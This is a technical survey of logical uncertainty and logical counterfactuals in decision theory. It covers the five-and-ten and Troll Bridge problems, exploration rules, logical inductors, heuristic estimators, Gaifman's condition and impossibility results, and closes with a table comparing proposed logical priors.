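*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* raises a different objection, that a short proof can lead from one statement to another even though the second isn't intuitively what would happen if the first were true. If so, the shortest proof can be misleading even when nobody has made the natural one longer. In the post's example, one action pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and every other action pays 5.

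### Can conditional probabilities do the job?

Probabilities conditional on an action are undefined when the action has probability 0, and as the hostile function showed, they can take any value when the action's probability is just above 0.

An agent that knows its own code can still be uncertain about its action, because its hardware might fail, but this uncertainty doesn't ensure that it chooses well. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would do badly in many other ways, so the expected payoff given that it goes right is low. This correctly forecasts what follows when the agent goes right, but it is a bad reason for a working agent to go left, because it doesn't measure what a working agent would gain by going right.

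Logical inductors make the difficulty worse, because they can assign an action a low probability long before anyone proves that the agent won't take it. *Counterfactual Induction*, a post that proposes an alternative, points out that traders can then change the conditional probabilities very cheaply. If the price of "the agent takes the ten" is $0.0001, neither "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" nor "the agent takes the ten and gets nothing" should cost more than that. A trader can therefore reverse the conditional forecast by moving prices of at most a hundredth of a cent.

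A judge could score "if A, then C" like any other sentence if its probability always equalled the conditional probability of C given A. But *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2022) explains David Lewis's 1976 proof that if an ordinary true-or-false sentence had this property and kept it under conditioning, its probability would equal that of C whenever A was compatible with both C and its negation.

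Égré and his co-authors avoid this result by adding a third truth value. On their account, "if A, then C" is neither true nor false when A is false, much like a bet that is called off. This gives conditionals the right probabilities, but a judge who scores only true and false sentences still has nothing to score when the agent doesn't take the action.

### Making the agent try everything

If untaken actions cause the trouble, one can make the agent take every action occasionally. *Troll Bridge*, a post by Demski, lists four rules of this kind:

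- If you prove that you won't take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability 0, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below some small number ε, take it.
- Take a random action with probability ε.

The rule about proofs is called the chicken rule. It blocks the usual spurious proofs, because an agent that proved it wouldn't take the ten would immediately take it. The other rules extend the idea to probabilities. Those that use ε also give the agent experience of each action.

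*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, by Scott Garrabrant, applies the version with a threshold of ε to the five-and-ten problem. Whenever the logical inductor gives taking the ten a probability below ε, the agent takes it. This settles the bets on what happens if the agent takes the ten, and a trader that priced the ten as worthless loses money. Since the trader started with limited wealth, it can't keep making that bet forever. The agent eventually takes the ten in all but about a fraction ε of the rounds. If ε is 1%, exploration costs the agent about five cents a round.

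In other problems, exploration can do far more harm. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski imagines a button that destroys the world, which an agent forced to explore would eventually press. If the agent had a 1% chance of pressing it each round, the world would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 rounds.

Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that the agent now has two ways of taking an action, by choosing it or by exploring, and they may have different consequences. He changes the payoff so that the agent gets the amount it takes plus a bonus that depends on the logical inductor's probability that it will take the five. In dollars, the payoff is

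A + 100 × P(the agent takes the five)

where A is the amount taken. With ε at 1%, the payoffs are:

| What the agent usually does | Probability of taking the five | Payoff if it takes the five | Payoff if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the five | 0.99 | $104 | $109 |
| takes the ten | 0.01 | $6 | $11 |

An agent that usually takes the five gets $104 in most rounds. But when it explores and takes the ten, it gets $109, because the logical inductor can't predict which rounds will be exploratory. The agent therefore learns from exploring that taking the ten always pays $5 more. It makes taking the ten its usual choice, which lowers its payoff to about $11.

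In a more familiar example from *Embedded Agency*, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it, but an applicant who would steal as a matter of policy won't be hired. Experience of random thefts therefore doesn't show what would happen to someone who decided to be a thief.

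These exploratory actions test the conditional "if the agent takes the ten" in rounds where the agent takes the ten unexpectedly. But the user of a module needs to know what would happen if the agent took the ten because the module recommended it.

### Choices in a situation that never arises

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns what the agent would have done had it learned something different. Suppose the agent sees a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and then takes $5 or $10. A powerful predictor doesn't see the bit but knows how the agent would respond to either value. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets $100 times the predictor's probability that the agent would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

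If we ignore exploration, an agent that always takes the ten gets $10 whichever bit it sees. An agent that takes the five on a 0 and the ten on a 1 gets $5 or $110, an average of $57.50. But a logical inductor gives the agent no reason to follow the better policy. If the agent sees a 0, it loses $5 by taking the five and gains nothing in return. If it sees a 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done after a 0. So it learns to take the ten every time.

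Updateless decision theory solves this by choosing a policy using the beliefs the agent had before it saw the bit. An ordinary Bayesian agent can go back to those beliefs, which are its prior. Garrabrant says a logical inductor's beliefs don't work this way, and that nobody knows how to combine the policy approach with logical uncertainty.

*Notes on logical priors* proposes a solution to a similar problem that uses a digit of π instead of the bit. Slepnev and Christiano apply their random-proof method to several theories at once, such as one in which the billionth digit is even and one in which it is odd, although one of the two is inconsistent. The agent also chooses a program to run rather than an action to take. If someone offers it a plain bet on the digit, it can choose a program that calculates the digit first, so it doesn't have to treat the two theories as equally good forever. But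 the method needs a suitable initial weighting of the theories, and it still relies on the shortest proofs being the natural ones.

### Values in impossible worlds

*Counterfactual Induction* goes further and replaces probabilities with numbers that make sense under false assumptions. The paper argues that people already reason like this. Someone who wonders how a shock to Estonia's lumber supply would affect pencil prices imagines the shock and reasons from it. They don't estimate the joint probability of the shock and a price change, then divide by the probability of the shock.

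The post's first attempt at defining the value of a sentence starts with a set of assumptions, which may contradict each other. The value is the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from the assumptions and the sentence together, divided by the length of the shortest such proof from the assumptions alone. It is low if adding the sentence makes a contradiction much easier to reach, and 1 if adding it makes no difference.

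On this definition, a sentence and its negation can both have a value of 1, when neither helps to derive a contradiction. The post therefore treats the ratio as an upper limit, after a technical adjustment to the denominator, and adds four other conditions:

- Sentences that are equivalent by simple truth-table reasoning, given the assumptions, have the same value.
- The values of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
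- The assumptions themselves have a value of 1.
- The value of "φ or ψ" is at most the sum of the values of φ and ψ.

Suppose the agent takes the five, but we assume that it takes the ten. We also assume the code of both programs, and that the payoff is exactly one of 0, 5 and 10. The shortest proof of a contradiction might take 1,000 lines, tracing the agent's code to show that it returns 5. If we add "the payoff is 0", we can reach a contradiction in perhaps 20 lines, since the payoff program returns 10 when the agent does. Ignoring the adjustment, the value of "the payoff is 0" is therefore at most 20/1,000, or 0.02. The same bound applies to "the payoff is 5". The value of "the payoff is 0 or 5" is then at most 0.04, so the value of "the payoff is 10" must be at least 0.96. This is the answer we wanted, and it doesn't depend on the agent ever taking the ten.

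But if the payoff program took 5,000 lines to run, the shortest contradiction would be the 1,000-line one whichever payoff we added. The upper limit would then be 1 for every payoff, so the conditions would no longer favour the right one. Proof length causes the same problem in the random-proof method.

The values needn't be probabilities, either. In the post's example, exactly one of four events must happen, and every group of one, two or three events has a value of about 1/2. If a market used a probability distribution, its prices for shares in the four groups of three would add up to $3, since each event is in three of them. The four shares are worth only $2 in total, so a trader could gain $1 by selling one of each. To avoid this loss, the market has to use values that aren't probabilities, which makes expected payoffs hard to interpret. If the four events are payoffs of $0, $10, $20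 and $30, multiplying each by 1/2 and adding gives $30, as if the best outcome were certain.

The author is fairly sure that suitable values exist whenever truth tables alone don't reveal a contradiction in the assumptions, but hasn't proved that the condition on "φ or ψ" is compatible with the others.

### The Troll Bridge

Demski's Troll Bridge problem, whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, challenges most of these repairs. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it crosses safely, or go through a stream, which is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and crossing is then worth −10.

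In the version about proofs, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each action pays and takes the action with the best proved payoff. If nothing it proves favours crossing, it stays off the bridge. It can then prove that crossing would be a disaster:

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
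2. The agent crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10. Since it does cross, arithmetic gives two different values for the same payoff and is therefore inconsistent.
3. The troll blows up the bridge, so the payoff really is −10.
4. So if "crossing pays −10" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, but not to its decision. An agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

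The version with probabilities leads to a worse decision. This agent maximizes expected payoff and follows the rule that it must cross if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if that rule makes the agent cross. An agent that thinks it has a 99.9% chance of crossing safely should expect a payoff of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98.

But if the agent had a proof that crossing yields −10, it could cross only because of the rule, not for the payoff, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. Such a proof would therefore imply that crossing does yield −10, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent becomes certain that crossing is bad, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001.

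Exploration doesn't help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski describes an agent that uses a logical inductor and explores occasionally. It may cross for a long time, receiving 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. He omits the details of the argument for this case. If he is right, a module can forecast an action's results accurately for a long time and then abandon those forecasts because of a valid proof. Once the agent stops crossing, the statement "if the agent crosses, it receives −10" is true as a material conditional, so a score based on truth would not penalize the module for believing it.

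One commenter thinks the reasoning is sane when put another way. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge will explode. Demski replies that a chess player judging a move has to work out what it leads to without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the move may look mad only because the player avoids it.

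He admits that such situations are probably rare, and that the problem may be too hard to solve. But each agent in these examples follows some form of the chicken rule, and dropping that rule would bring back spurious proofs, which are much more common. According to Demski, Eisenstat's problem was originally meant as a counterexample to proof-length methods, so those aren't an easy solution either.

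Demski's later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, suggests that an agent keep both an ordinary conditional expectation and a counterfactual expectation for each action, and use the counterfactual one to decide. He argues that a bookmaker can exploit an agent whose two expectations differ, so they should agree in situations that really occur. But they don't have to agree inside a hypothetical argument.

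Suppose the conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. If we imagine a proof that crossing yields −10, the conditional expectation has to fall, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent would then still cross because it expected a good result, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof that crossing is bad would no longer make crossing bad, so Löb's theorem wouldn't apply. A troll could instead punish any agent whose two expectations differ. Demski thinks this problem would be uninteresting, since the troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectations, and agents that do decide that way don't cross.

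The proposal still needs rules that make the estimates agree in practice without forcing them to agree in every hypothetical. Demski says he hasn't constructed such a system. Until someone does, the proposal shows which step of the Troll Bridge proof to reject but doesn't provide a way to calculate a module's estimates.

### What should stay the same?

*Counterfactuals, thick and thin* questions whether a counterfactual has a single correct answer. Suppose you guess that a coin will land heads, and it lands tails. If you had guessed tails, how would the coin have landed? The answer is tails if we hold the coin's result fixed, but heads if we instead hold fixed that your guess was wrong.

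The second answer is silly, because we know guessing doesn't affect the coin. But if the coin is fair and independent of the guess, the probabilities of the four combinations of guess and result don't favour either answer. The post calls any answer that fits the probabilities a thin counterfactual, and uses "thick" for a concept that also identifies the natural answer. A causal model gives a thick counterfactual for the coin. The post says nobody has formalized thick counterfactuals for logical uncertainty, where a logical inductor provides only probabilities.

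The five-and-ten problem allows the same kind of choice. The agent takes 5 and gets 5, so the payoff is 5, the payoff minus the amount taken is 0, and the two amounts add up to 10. If we now imagine that the agent takes 10, we can keep any one of these facts:

| What stays the same | Payoff if the agent takes the ten |
|---|---|
| the payoff | $5 |
| the payoff minus the amount taken | $10 |
| the payoff plus the amount taken | $0 |

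All three answers fit what happened. We prefer $10 because we have read the payoff program and know that it returns the agent's output. A commenter on the post suggests holding the simpler fact fixed, but admits that which facts count as simple depends on how one describes the problem.

*Embedded Agency* explains why the right answer seems obvious from outside: we treat the payoff program as having a slot where we can put different agents. The agent can't observe where that slot is. If the world contains copies of the agent or good predictions of it, even an outsider has to decide whether changing the agent's action should change those too. The paper accepts that people may be fooling themselves about correct counterfactuals, but it says that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain how people manage to take the $10.

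*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the choice explicit for interacting agents. Game theory normally assumes that if one agent changed its behaviour, the others' policies would stay the same. The paper points out that this can be wrong when the agents' policies are functionally related, as they are for two copies of the same program. It therefore specifies the possible relations as part of the problem and tests whether each agent's behaviour is a best response given them. In its example of a prisoner's dilemma played once, mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium. Under the usual assumption it can't be, because each agent would gain by defecting while the other kept cooperating.

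## Which properties have been asked of a module, and can they be had together?

Approaches based on a score, a consistency test or a betting market each start from one standard and derive its consequences. Another approach is to list several properties a good module should have and find out which conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues call this a common tactic in a field where nobody has a full solution.

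### Four properties from a workshop

Participants at MIRI's December 2013 workshop looked for properties that a prior should have in addition to coherence. Hahn reports that they settled, very roughly, on four. S is again the finite set of sentences a mathematician keeps in mind.

- A program can compute the prior and quickly approximate the result of updating on a new axiom.
- As S grows to include the whole language, the probabilities approach a coherent limit, and this limit doesn't depend on the order in which sentences join S.
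- A sentence of length ℓ gets a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, unless coherence forces it to be 0.
- After an update on "90% of these statements are true", each statement gets a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence demands otherwise.

The minimum of 2^−ℓ is meant to avoid negligible probabilities for statements that might turn out to be true. For a sentence of 30 symbols, the minimum is only about one in a billion, but Bayesian updating can raise that to any level, whereas it can never raise a probability of 0.

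According to Hahn, Demski's random theories approach a coherent limit and respect the minimum. They seem hard to compute quickly, and they fail the 90% test on short statements. That test took up most of the workshop's discussion, because the property behind it is hard to state formally.

### Seventeen properties

In January 2015, MIRI released *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, a survey by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. In *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop*, Eisenstat (2015) counts eight desirable properties in the survey and proposes to discuss which priors have which properties. He also wants properties that concern counterfactuals, which decisions depend on.

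The list that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 has seventeen entries:

| Property | Reason for wanting it | Do logical inductors have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | Nobody could use the method otherwise | yes |
| Coherence in the limit | Beliefs reached with unlimited time to think should be consistent | yes |
| Approximate coherence before the limit | Otherwise a module could give 100% to each of two incompatible claims until it can check them | yes |
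| Learning of frequencies | Near-certainty that a far digit of π is 9, without any reason, is suspicious | yes |
| Calibration | Claims given 30% shouldn't come true 80% of the time | yes |
| Non-dogmatism | Bayes's rule can't move a probability away from 0 or 1 | yes |
| Non-dogmatism about whole theories | Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and all of them together should get a positive probability | yes |
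| Prediction at least as good as Solomonoff's, given enough time | Solomonoff's method sets a high standard, though no program can run it | yes |
| Approximate agreement with Bayes's rule | The rule is a good account of learning from observation | yes |
| Introspection | Someone who knows a thing should know that they know it | yes |
| Self-trust | Someone working on a hard problem should expect their later beliefs to be more accurate | yes |
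| Resistance to practical Dutch books | Resistance to every Dutch book would take logical omniscience | yes |
| Gaifman's condition: certainty about a rule after seeing all its cases | A good reasoner generalizes from examples | no |
| Efficiency | The aim is to reason with limited computing power | no |
| Effort directed at the claims a decision depends on | Thinking has costs | no |
| Sensible answers about impossible cases | Mathematicians can say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false | unclear |
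| Use of old evidence | Mercury's orbit supported general relativity, though astronomers had known about it long before | unclear |

Many of these requests predate the recent work. Good proposed a weaker form of coherence in 1950, and in 1967 Savage asked for a version of probability theory that accounts for the effort of thinking. Some requests remain open to dispute. Garrabrant and colleagues aren't sure that introspection is desirable, because it is unclear where the demand stops, for example whether a reasoner must also know that it knows that it knows.

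It matters that a module is asked to follow Bayes's rule only approximately. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that if a computable, coherent reasoner updates by the exact rule on each theorem it sees, an adversary can keep the reasoner's probabilities swinging up and down.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors to have only two of these properties, computability and resistance to practical Dutch books. The other ten that logical inductors have follow from those two. The researchers take this as evidence that their criterion captures part of good reasoning, much as people defend ordinary probability theory by pointing to how much follows from avoiding Dutch books. They concede that people can disagree about how well an inductor satisfies a property that holds only in the limit, or with errors that shrink slowly.

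### Judging an estimate by the arguments behind it

A property that holds in the limit is little help in judging a guess made today. Mathematicians judge such a guess by whether it was reasonable given the arguments the person making it had considered.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with primes. Let N be a billion, and let Y be the number of primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N. About one in a billion integers of that size is prime, and the interval contains a thousand billion integers, so a good estimate of Y is 1,000. We can be quite confident that Y is between 500 and 2,000, although proving it might take a search too long for any computer.

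*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano and others, 2022) introduced the heuristic estimator to make this kind of reasoning exact. The estimator is a hypothetical algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). Like a proof checker, it doesn't search for arguments itself. It treats two parts of an expression as independent until it is given an argument that they are connected.

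Suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, and the average of those values is 4.5.

| Arguments supplied | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| none | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| a proof that the digit for √101 is 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| the same, and a proof that the digit for √102 is 4 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
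| proofs for all twenty digits | 78 |

The sum is 78, but 90 was the right estimate for someone who had calculated nothing. If the only argument supplied then shows that the digit for √101 is 5, 6, 7 or 8, the estimate should rise to 92, because those digits average 6.5. A score based on truth would penalize this correct change, because 92 is further from 78 than 90 is.

A good estimator should also estimate a constant as that constant, and its estimate of 2X + 3Y should be twice its estimate of X plus three times its estimate of Y. If one of the arguments contains a proof that Y is at least 0, the estimate of Y should be at least 0. Irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the estimate. This would help against the adversary who lowers the probability of Goldbach's conjecture by proving conditionals about digits of π, because those proofs never use the conjecture and an estimator reads the whole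 argument instead of only its conclusion. But this last property is only an informal suggestion in the 2022 paper, as Christiano and colleagues note.

Their own addition is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If an estimator with no arguments could tell that the proof about √101 would raise its estimate to 91, it should already have answered 91. In symbols, whenever Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π,

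G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

They call this iterated estimation. A related property, error orthogonality, concerns estimates of different quantities. For any X and Y, and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The equation rules out cases where the estimator leaves available information unused. Suppose that, by its own calculation, its estimate of Y is too low on average whenever its estimate of X is high. Adding some multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate would then improve the Y estimate.

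Both properties are hard to test. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing any question about its own output and returning the required answer. It may also be a complicated program, which makes it hard to work out what it should estimate about itself. So Christiano and colleagues also consider accuracy, which requires the errors to average to zero over a known distribution of expressions and to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors.

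Even that can require too much computation. One of their test problems is to estimate the average product of several correlated, normally distributed quantities. They prove that finding an accurate linear estimator, which is a simple kind, is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They conjecture that no accurate estimator of any kind is practical to compute for this problem. Approximate accuracy is easier to achieve, at least under some assumptions about the predictors.

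These properties concern how the estimator turns arguments into an estimate, but not who chose the arguments. In the five-and-ten problem, an adversary could supply only arguments that make taking the ten look bad. The estimator could respond correctly to every one, and its user would still take the five.

### No program can be right about every theorem

The simplest property to ask of a module is that it give 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes, with any values at all for undecidable sentences. No program can do this. If one could, we could use it to build a program that answers "yes" to every sentence with a probability above 1/2 and "no" to every other. That program would have to answer "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, but any such program fails on a sentence that amounts to "the program answers 'no' to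 this sentence". The theorem about trollable reasoners relies on the same argument.

Two sets are recursively inseparable if no algorithm can sort the members of one from the members of the other. The theorems of Peano arithmetic and the sentences it refutes are such a pair.

The argument depends only on which of the module's probabilities are above one half. It therefore rules out even a module that gives every theorem 0.51 and every refutable sentence 0.49, however long the module takes to answer. Any program that assigns fixed probabilities must put some theorem at or below one half, or some refutable sentence above it.

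The usual solution is to let the probabilities change over time. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a post on a coherence condition for predictors, calls a prior computably approximable if each of its probabilities is the limit of numbers that a computable process outputs. A module that gives every sentence 0.5 until it finds a proof or disproof has the right limit for every theorem and every refutable sentence. Logical inductors also have a fully coherent limit.

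### The price of learning from examples

Computability conflicts with another property on the long list, Gaifman's condition. Under this condition, a reasoner's probability for a rule of the form "for every n, such-and-such holds of n" should approach 1 as it sees more and more cases and all of them satisfy the rule. The condition applies to rules whose individual cases can each be checked by calculation, which logicians call Π₁ sentences. Goldbach's conjecture is one, because we can check any particular even number.

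Hutter and colleagues show that, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, Gaifman's condition is incompatible with a strict form of open-mindedness, which gives a positive probability to every sentence that has a model. The condition is compatible with a weaker version of that demand. The consistency of Peano arithmetic shows how the conflict can arise. For each number n, Peano arithmetic proves that n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction. Under Gaifman's condition, a reasoner who is certain of every one of these cases must also be certain that arithmetic is consistent, and must give its inconsistency a probability of 0. But the sentence stating that inconsistency has a model, since Peano arithmetic can't refute it.

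The sentence with probability 0 is false, but at a MIRI workshop in July 2013 Will Sawin and Demski found a worse loss, which affects true sentences. These have the form "for every m there is an n such that …", which logicians call Π₂. The twin prime conjecture is an example of this form. It says that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2. According to the abstract that MIRI published in 2014, a module that assigns certainty to true Π₁ sentences and has some plausible coherence properties must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π₂ sentences.

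A short argument shows that the limit can even be 0. It needs these assumptions:

- A program computes the module's probability for each sentence on each day, and the probability of each sentence approaches a limit.
- The limit is 1 for every true Π₁ sentence.
- The limits are coherent in a weak sense. A sentence never has a lower limit than one that entails it by logic alone, and the limits of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.

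The quining trick lets us write a sentence G that amounts to "for every k, there is a day after day k on which the module gives G a probability below 1/k". G is a Π₂ sentence, and it is true exactly when the module's limit for G is 0.

1. Suppose G is false. Then there is some number, say 50, such that the module never gives G less than 1/50 after day 50.
2. "The module never gives G less than 1/50 after day 50" is a true Π₁ sentence, so its limit is 1.
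3. That sentence entails "not G". So the limit of "not G" is 1, and the limit of G is 0.
4. But G never falls below 1/50 after day 50, so its limit can't be 0. The supposition was wrong, and G is true.

Since G is true, the probabilities the module assigns to it converge to 0, and updating by Bayes's rule can't raise a probability of 0. The argument doesn't show that this would happen with the twin prime conjecture, or with anything else a mathematician is likely to ask about.

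Garrabrant and colleagues state that no computable module can both be coherent in the limit and satisfy Gaifman's condition. The argument about inseparable sets, repeated one level up, shows why. A machine that could look up whether any Π₁ sentence is true could calculate the module's limits to any accuracy, because "the probability stays within 0.01 of this value from day N on" is a Π₁ sentence. Those limits would separate the sentences that follow from arithmetic plus the true Π₁ sentences from the sentences that these refute. But no such machine can separate them, because it fails on a sentence that amounts to "the machine answers 'no' to this sentence", just as an ordinary program fails on the counterpart of that sentence.

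Logical inductors don't satisfy Gaifman's condition, as the sentence G shows. G is true exactly when, for every k, its price drops below 1/k on some day after day k. Suppose an inductor learns from Peano arithmetic, whose axioms we take to be true. If G were true, its limiting price would be 0. But Peano arithmetic can't refute a true sentence, and the limiting price of an unrefuted sentence is always above 0. So G is false, and for some k its price never drops below 1/k after day k. Anyone can check this rule one day at a time, and it holds every day. Yet the rule's limiting price is below $1, because a limiting price of $1 would require G's to be 0.

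This seems the better choice for someone who bets. A reasoner who sells shares in a true rule at 99 cents loses a cent a share, while one who gives a true sentence a probability of 0 would stake any amount against it.

Computability can also count in favour of a rule about infinitely many cases. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* studies probabilities on spaces generated by a countable list of basic events. It proves that if such probabilities are computable, they add up over infinitely many exclusive events as well as over finitely many, and it concludes that limited agents should obey the rule for infinitely many. Gaifman's condition is the counterpart of that rule for sentences about all the whole numbers, but no program can reach the coherent limits that satisfy it.

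### Should a module keep its early probabilities?

People disagree about whether a module should keep its earlier probability for some purposes after it learns the answer to a mathematical question. Neither list includes this property.

The dispute comes from a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100).

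*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* replaces the coin with the millionth digit of π. You win if the digit is odd and pay if it is even. You can calculate the digit once you receive the offer, but you have to choose your decision rule before then. When the predictor asks for the money, you have a proof that the digit is even, so you know the "odd" case is logically impossible.

The post argues for paying by imagining an AI that has to write a program to face this offer. The program will be able to calculate the digit, but the AI can't. The AI gets the winnings and only has to decide whether the program pays. At even odds, it should write a program that pays even when it has the proof. If the AI itself would refuse in the program's place, it would be writing a successor that disagrees with it. An AI that always acts as it would have committed itself to act therefore needs a fixed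 "logical prior" that it keeps using after it knows the answers.

One commenter gives an example in support of treating the two kinds of coin alike. Suppose an ordinary fact is locked in a safe whose combination you can work out by solving a mathematical problem. Not knowing the fact then feels just like not knowing the solution.

Other commenters think the problem isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what you would have done after verifying that it is even, but checking would have shown you that it is odd. One reply is that the predictor could use whichever conditional has the shorter proof, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" or "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay". But a spurious conditional can also have the shorter proof. Another commenter asks why an agent should lose money merely because somebody finds a short proof about the digit.

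It may also matter who chose the digit. The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the predictor's plans, but a predictor that picks a digit of π may have calculated it first. If it always picks even digits, people who pay lose $100 every time. The commenter who raises this point says the predictor's role no longer matters if the game uses the millionth digit whatever the predictor wants, but then we need to know where the game came from.

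One commenter also objects that a calculation and a coin toss give different kinds of information. The toss reveals which of several possible worlds you are in, while the calculation shows that no world has an odd digit there, which is a reason to re-evaluate the whole policy. The commenter tentatively answers "don't pay up".

The case for paying also depends on when the prior is fixed, and the argument for a fixed prior gives no basis for choosing that time. If p is the prior probability that the digit is odd, the policy of paying is worthwhile when 10,000p is more than 100(1 − p), which is when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. An author who fixes the prior before calculating anything has p = 0.5 and writes a program that pays, but one who first spends a minute calculating the digit finds that it is even, so has p = 0 and writes a program that refuses.

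Another comment separates the question of what kind of AI to write from the question of which decision theory to follow oneself, which are often treated as one in this debate. A fixed logical prior is very likely the right answer to the first, but the answer to the second is much less clear. Neither question affects an ordinary bet. Someone who has calculated the digit and is offered even money on it should bet according to the calculation.

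*thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* makes a distinction that suits this compromise, between a logical prior, which assigns degrees of belief to sentences, and predictions about a slow calculation made under time pressure. A module could supply both by storing its early probabilities and answering ordinary questions with its latest ones. The decision procedure would then have to specify which to use, and nobody yet knows how agents that use logical inductors should choose policies from early beliefs.

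### How the proposals compare

In April 2016, MIRI summed up its previous year's work by saying that it could make a module respect logical relations or match frequencies, but found it difficult to get both at once. Its approach to frequencies was the Benford test, and for logical relations it pointed to a modified version of Demski's prior. The original prior draws random sentences, while the modified one draws random programs that print possibly infinite lists of sentences. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that this gives some infinite lists, taken as a whole, a positive probability. *a problem with the modified demski prior* argues that the modified prior lacks the good properties of Solomonoff's method on questions about the outside world, but describes the argument as a proof sketch with a gap at the end.

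Logical inductors had both properties later the same year. In the table, "failed" means there is a counterexample or an impossibility proof, or a proposal's own authors admit the failure. "Unknown" means the works discussed give neither a proof nor a counterexample.

| Property | Demski's random theories | Prior of Hutter and colleagues | Modified Demski prior | Eisenstat's untrollable prior | Logical inductor |
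|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program can approximate it | proved | failed | proved | proved | proved |
| Coherent in the limit | proved | proved | proved | proved | proved |
| Respects logical relations before proving them | unknown | unknown | proved | unknown | proved |
| Matches frequencies | failed | unknown | unknown | unknown | proved |
| Gives every unrefuted sentence a positive probability | proved | failed | proved | proved | proved |
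| Becomes certain of every true Π₁ sentence | failed | proved | failed | failed | failed |
| Settles down even if an adversary orders the theorems | unknown | unknown | unknown | proved | proved |
| Fast enough to use | unknown | failed | unknown | unknown | failed |

The impossibility results settle much of the row on Π₁ sentences. If a program can approximate a prior and the prior is coherent in the limit, it can't also satisfy Gaifman's condition. *An Untrollable Mathematician* proves that Eisenstat's prior converges to a coherent distribution, so that distribution must give some true Π₁ sentence a probability below 1. The prior of Hutter and colleagues satisfies the condition, but Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate it.

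The table has no column for heuristic estimators because nobody has yet built a general one. If it had a row for sensible estimates about actions not taken, no entry would read "proved". Garrabrant and colleagues said in 2016 that it was unclear whether logical inductors give such estimates, and the example of the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem has since shown that their criterion alone doesn't guarantee them.
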